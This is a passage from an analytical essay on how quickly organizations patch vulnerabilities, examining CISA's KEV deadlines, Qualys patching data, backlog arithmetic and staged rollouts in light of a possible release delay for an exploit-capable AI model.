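That 63% is a relative difference. The absolute difference averaged about 15 percentage points, which implies that agencies fixed roughly 39% on time and other organizations 24%. For critical vulnerabilities with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organizations 34.2%. When Edwards gave more weight to the vulnerabilities Bitsight found most often, organizations as a whole fixed 40% by the deadline.

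The results varied widely between flaws. Organizations fixed BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows remote-desktop service, on time in more than 60% of cases. They fixed one critical flaw in Microsoft Exchange, present at about 6% of organizations, on time in around 9% of cases.

Agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline, although CISA granted no waivers and required them to report their progress, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Stricter enforcement might have had a larger effect.

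Suppose the deadlines caused the whole difference, and the same rule applied to everyone. If owners patch at a constant rate, raising the on-time share from 24% to 39% means patching about 1.8 times as fast (ln 0.61 / ln 0.76 ≈ 1.8). A 63-day delay would allow as much patching as a 113-day delay does now, leaving 19% of instances open on the Qualys curve instead of 27%. That would be a useful gain, but the estimate probably overstates what deadlines alone can do.

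### Why listed flaws get fixed sooner

Owners may fix KEV vulnerabilities sooner because of the attacks and vendor warnings that often come before a listing, rather than because of the listing itself. Suppose a vendor warns its customers on Monday, CISA lists the flaw on Wednesday and a company installs the patch on Thursday. The company appears to have responded to the listing within a day, although its staff may have been working on the patch since Monday.

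It is also unclear whether deadlines make organizations patch faster. Edwards found that organizations generally fixed flaws faster when CISA had set a shorter deadline, even though the deadlines bound almost none of the organizations in the sample. CISA and the organizations may both have been reacting to the danger the flaws posed. Flaws with a one-week deadline were nearly twice as likely as the rest to have been used in ransomware attacks, and organizations fixed ransomware flaws about 2.5 times as fast as other KEV vulnerabilities.

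The comparison between federal agencies and everyone else is better evidence, because both groups faced the same flaws and could read the same news. But many agencies are large, and large organizations patch faster. CISA also scans agencies' internet-facing systems and collects reports on their progress, and an older directive already covered serious flaws on those systems. The 15-point difference may therefore reflect CISA's oversight as a whole, or habits that agencies had before 2021. Comparing both groups before and after the catalog began would help separate these explanations, but Edwards' data cover only 2023.

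### Three days instead of two weeks

CISA's June 2026 directive will provide another test. It cuts the shortest standard deadline to three days but lets agencies postpone more of their patching. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera of CISA expects the directive to free up time for the most urgent patches.

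Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

For the most urgent flaws, agencies also have to investigate whether attackers have already broken in. CISA's guidance, summarized in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, gives an hour-by-hour plan. Within two hours of a listing, staff should determine whether the flaw requires an investigation. Before patching, they should save evidence that would be lost if the machine were switched off. They should finish a report on any break-in within 72 hours. The investigation may occupy some of the people who would otherwise be installing patches.

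The new timetable will also affect some private companies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December, the day the deadlines take effect for agencies. It is too early to measure the effect of either change.

The response to PHP2Shell is early evidence of what an urgent warning can achieve. The PHP team announced the release a day in advance so website owners could prepare (VirusTotal, 2026). Many still spent release day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). CISA's deadline for agencies was eight days after the patches came out.

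On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". We can't infer from this how many website owners had patched, because the firewall rules that the PHP team had prepared with Cloudflare and others may have protected many who hadn't. Three days earlier, DiMolfetta had reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear, and Arghire had reported that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP.

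### The first-week limit

About 60% of KEV instances were still open a week after detection in each of the four yearly cycles Qualys analyzed. The last column of the table is the number open on the day of listing minus the number still open a week after listing.

| Cycle | Total instances | Open 7 days after detection | Closed in the first week after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 68.7 million | 62.1% | 9.8 million |
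| 2022–23 | 120.8 million | 63.5% | 25.3 million |
| 2023–24 | 295.8 million | 58.3% | 60.4 million |
| 2024–25 | 527.3 million | 60.2% | 93.3 million |

Qualys calls this limit a "speed of light" for patching by people, and concludes that companies can exceed it only by automating. However, the number of instances that owners closed in the first week grew more than ninefold in three years. If IT departments had run out of staff time, that number would have levelled off as the workload grew, and the share still open would have risen sharply.

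Fixed schedules explain the steady 60% better. A company that installs its patches every 17 or 18 days will install about 40% of them within a week, however many it receives. Qualys itself mentions testing and restrictions on when staff may change a system. Automated tools can also follow a slow schedule, as Windows Autopatch does when it makes most computers wait a week or more for a patch so that faulty updates can be caught. Automating the work would therefore raise the share of patches installed in the first week only if owners also agreed to shorten the wait.

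### What a burst of patches does to the queue

A release delay can slow patching if it produces more updates than IT departments can handle. Suppose a department can test and install 50 updates a week and normally receives 40, so it has no backlog. Then a withheld model helps maintainers find many flaws, and for four weeks the department receives 80 updates a week. The backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 120. An update that arrives at the end of the fourth week waits about 17 days for its turn (120/50 = 2.4 weeks).

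After the burst, the backlog shrinks by only ten updates a week because 40 new ones still arrive. The department needs another 12 weeks to catch up, so a four-week burst slows its patching for 16 weeks.

If the burst comes in the first four weeks of a 63-day delay, the department has five weeks to reduce the backlog, and 70 updates are still waiting when the model comes out. If it comes in the last four weeks, 120 are waiting.

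Sorting the updates by urgency can keep the most important ones from being delayed. If 60% of the 80 weekly updates can wait, as at the agency CISA examined, only 32 are urgent, and the department can install all of them in the week they arrive. The total backlog still reaches 120, but it contains only the less urgent updates. Attackers with a newly released model may still exploit some of the flaws those updates would fix.

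This may be roughly what happened in the latest Qualys cycle. The number of instances rose by 78%, and a larger share stayed open, yet the median time from detection to closure remained nine days. If departments had handled updates in the order they arrived, a growing backlog would have lengthened the median wait. The steady median suggests they kept fixing some flaws promptly and left more of the others for later.

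One update can fix many flaws. Firefox users could install all 271 of Mozilla's fixes by restarting the browser once, so a burst of discoveries in software like this adds little work for the people who install updates. The work grows much more when each flaw affects a different product that staff have to test separately.

### How much the Qualys data support automation

Qualys argues that growing volume caused the slowdown of 2024–25 and that manual patching has reached its limit. The previous year's results are hard to reconcile with this. From 2022–23 to 2023–24, the number of instances rose by 145%, almost twice the next year's percentage increase, yet owners patched faster at every point on the curve. They may have had spare capacity that year and used it up by the next, or something else, such as a different mix of products, may have made patching easier in one year and harder in the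 next.

Owners also closed 480 million instances in the latest cycle, up 68% from the year before. By this measure, capacity grew almost as fast as the workload.

Changes in the sample complicate the comparison further. Qualys attributes the growth in closed instances partly to broader coverage of organizations, but its longer analysis says that the number of organizations grew only modestly and that each had more open flaws. An organization's count can rise because attackers are exploiting more flaws, or because it has started scanning machines it previously ignored. In the second case, the rise reflects more complete data, since the machines were already vulnerable.

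Faster scanning and a better list of machines might reduce the part of the slowdown that happened before detection. CISA (2026) now requires agencies to identify and tag all their publicly exposed machines.

Qualys also sells the automation it recommends. It says that the fastest organizations succeed by removing human delays rather than by having larger teams, but it gives no figures comparing automated organizations with the rest. Its data show that patching is slow and that the first-week share has barely changed, but not how much automation would help.

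Some obstacles are organizational. Security teams often find flaws that only the IT department is allowed to patch. The experts Edwards consulted recommended giving security teams the authority to patch at-risk systems and tying managers' pay to patching targets. A company could do both without buying new software, though Edwards didn't measure their effect.

### Weekly releases and automatic installation

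Browser makers have shortened the wait for updates, and Firefox and Chrome now both release them weekly. If developers finish fixes at random times during the week, the average fix waits 3.5 days for the next release, not counting any extra testing time. The median wait was 19 days, including testing, for the Firefox fixes from February and March that Xiao and colleagues studied. Measuring that wait again would show how much time Mozilla has saved.

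Even with weekly releases, a fast attacker can have time to exploit a bug before users can get the fix. If a fix becomes visible at a random time during the week, there is about a five-in-seven chance that it will be public for more than two days before its release. Two days is the time GLM 5.3 was allowed for its attacks on Firefox.

Microsoft has reduced a different delay, the one between installing an update and restarting the computer. Its hotpatching feature changes Windows while it is running, so most monthly security updates take effect immediately and computers need a scheduled restart only about once a quarter. This saves a few days at most on an office computer, but it could save more on servers, where staff may have to wait weeks for a suitable time to restart.

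The best evidence for automatic patching comes from laptops and desktops. Owners patch these much faster than they patch servers, and Qualys credits automated tools for the short repair times.

Part of that difference would exist without automation, because restarting a laptop interrupts one person, while restarting a database server can stop a whole company's work. A fairer test would compare similar servers with and without automatic updates. Qualys doesn't recommend automatic patching everywhere. For systems that are hard to take offline, it suggests automating temporary protections, such as isolating a machine or blocking the traffic an attack would use, while the patch goes through the normal approval process.

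### Updates that break things

Owners have good reason to be cautious about updates, since a faulty one can do as much damage as an attack. If a vendor's update causes a serious unforeseen problem that is worse than the vulnerability, CISA removes the vulnerability from its KEV catalog until the vendor fixes the update.

Installing updates in stages limits the damage from faulty updates but leaves most computers vulnerable for longer. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and one update in 200 disables every computer that installs it. Sending each update to all the computers at once would disable 50 per update on average. If the company tries each update on 100 computers first and stops when they fail, the average falls to 0.5. But the other 9,900 computers stay open to attack for about another week.

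Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is during that week. Suppose an attack would compromise 1,000 of the computers, and that losing a computer to an attacker is as bad as losing it to a faulty update:

| Chance of an attack during the wait | Computers lost to attack, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Install in stages |
| 1 in 20 | 50 | About equal |
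| 1 in 5 | 200 | Install everywhere at once |

The numbers are invented, and a break-in usually does more harm than a crash, so installing everywhere at once would make sense at even lower chances of attack. But the example shows why one rule doesn't suit every patch. Attackers have ignored the great majority of vulnerabilities, so owners could usually test an update for a week without much risk. Waiting is much harder to justify for a flaw already under attack.

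As long as a release delay keeps attackers from getting a model that can easily turn any patch into an exploit, owners can keep installing most updates in stages. Once attackers have such a model, the chance of an attack rises for ordinary patches too, and owners have to accept either more faulty updates or more break-ins. They can reduce both risks if they use the delay to build faster tests and a reliable way to undo a bad update.
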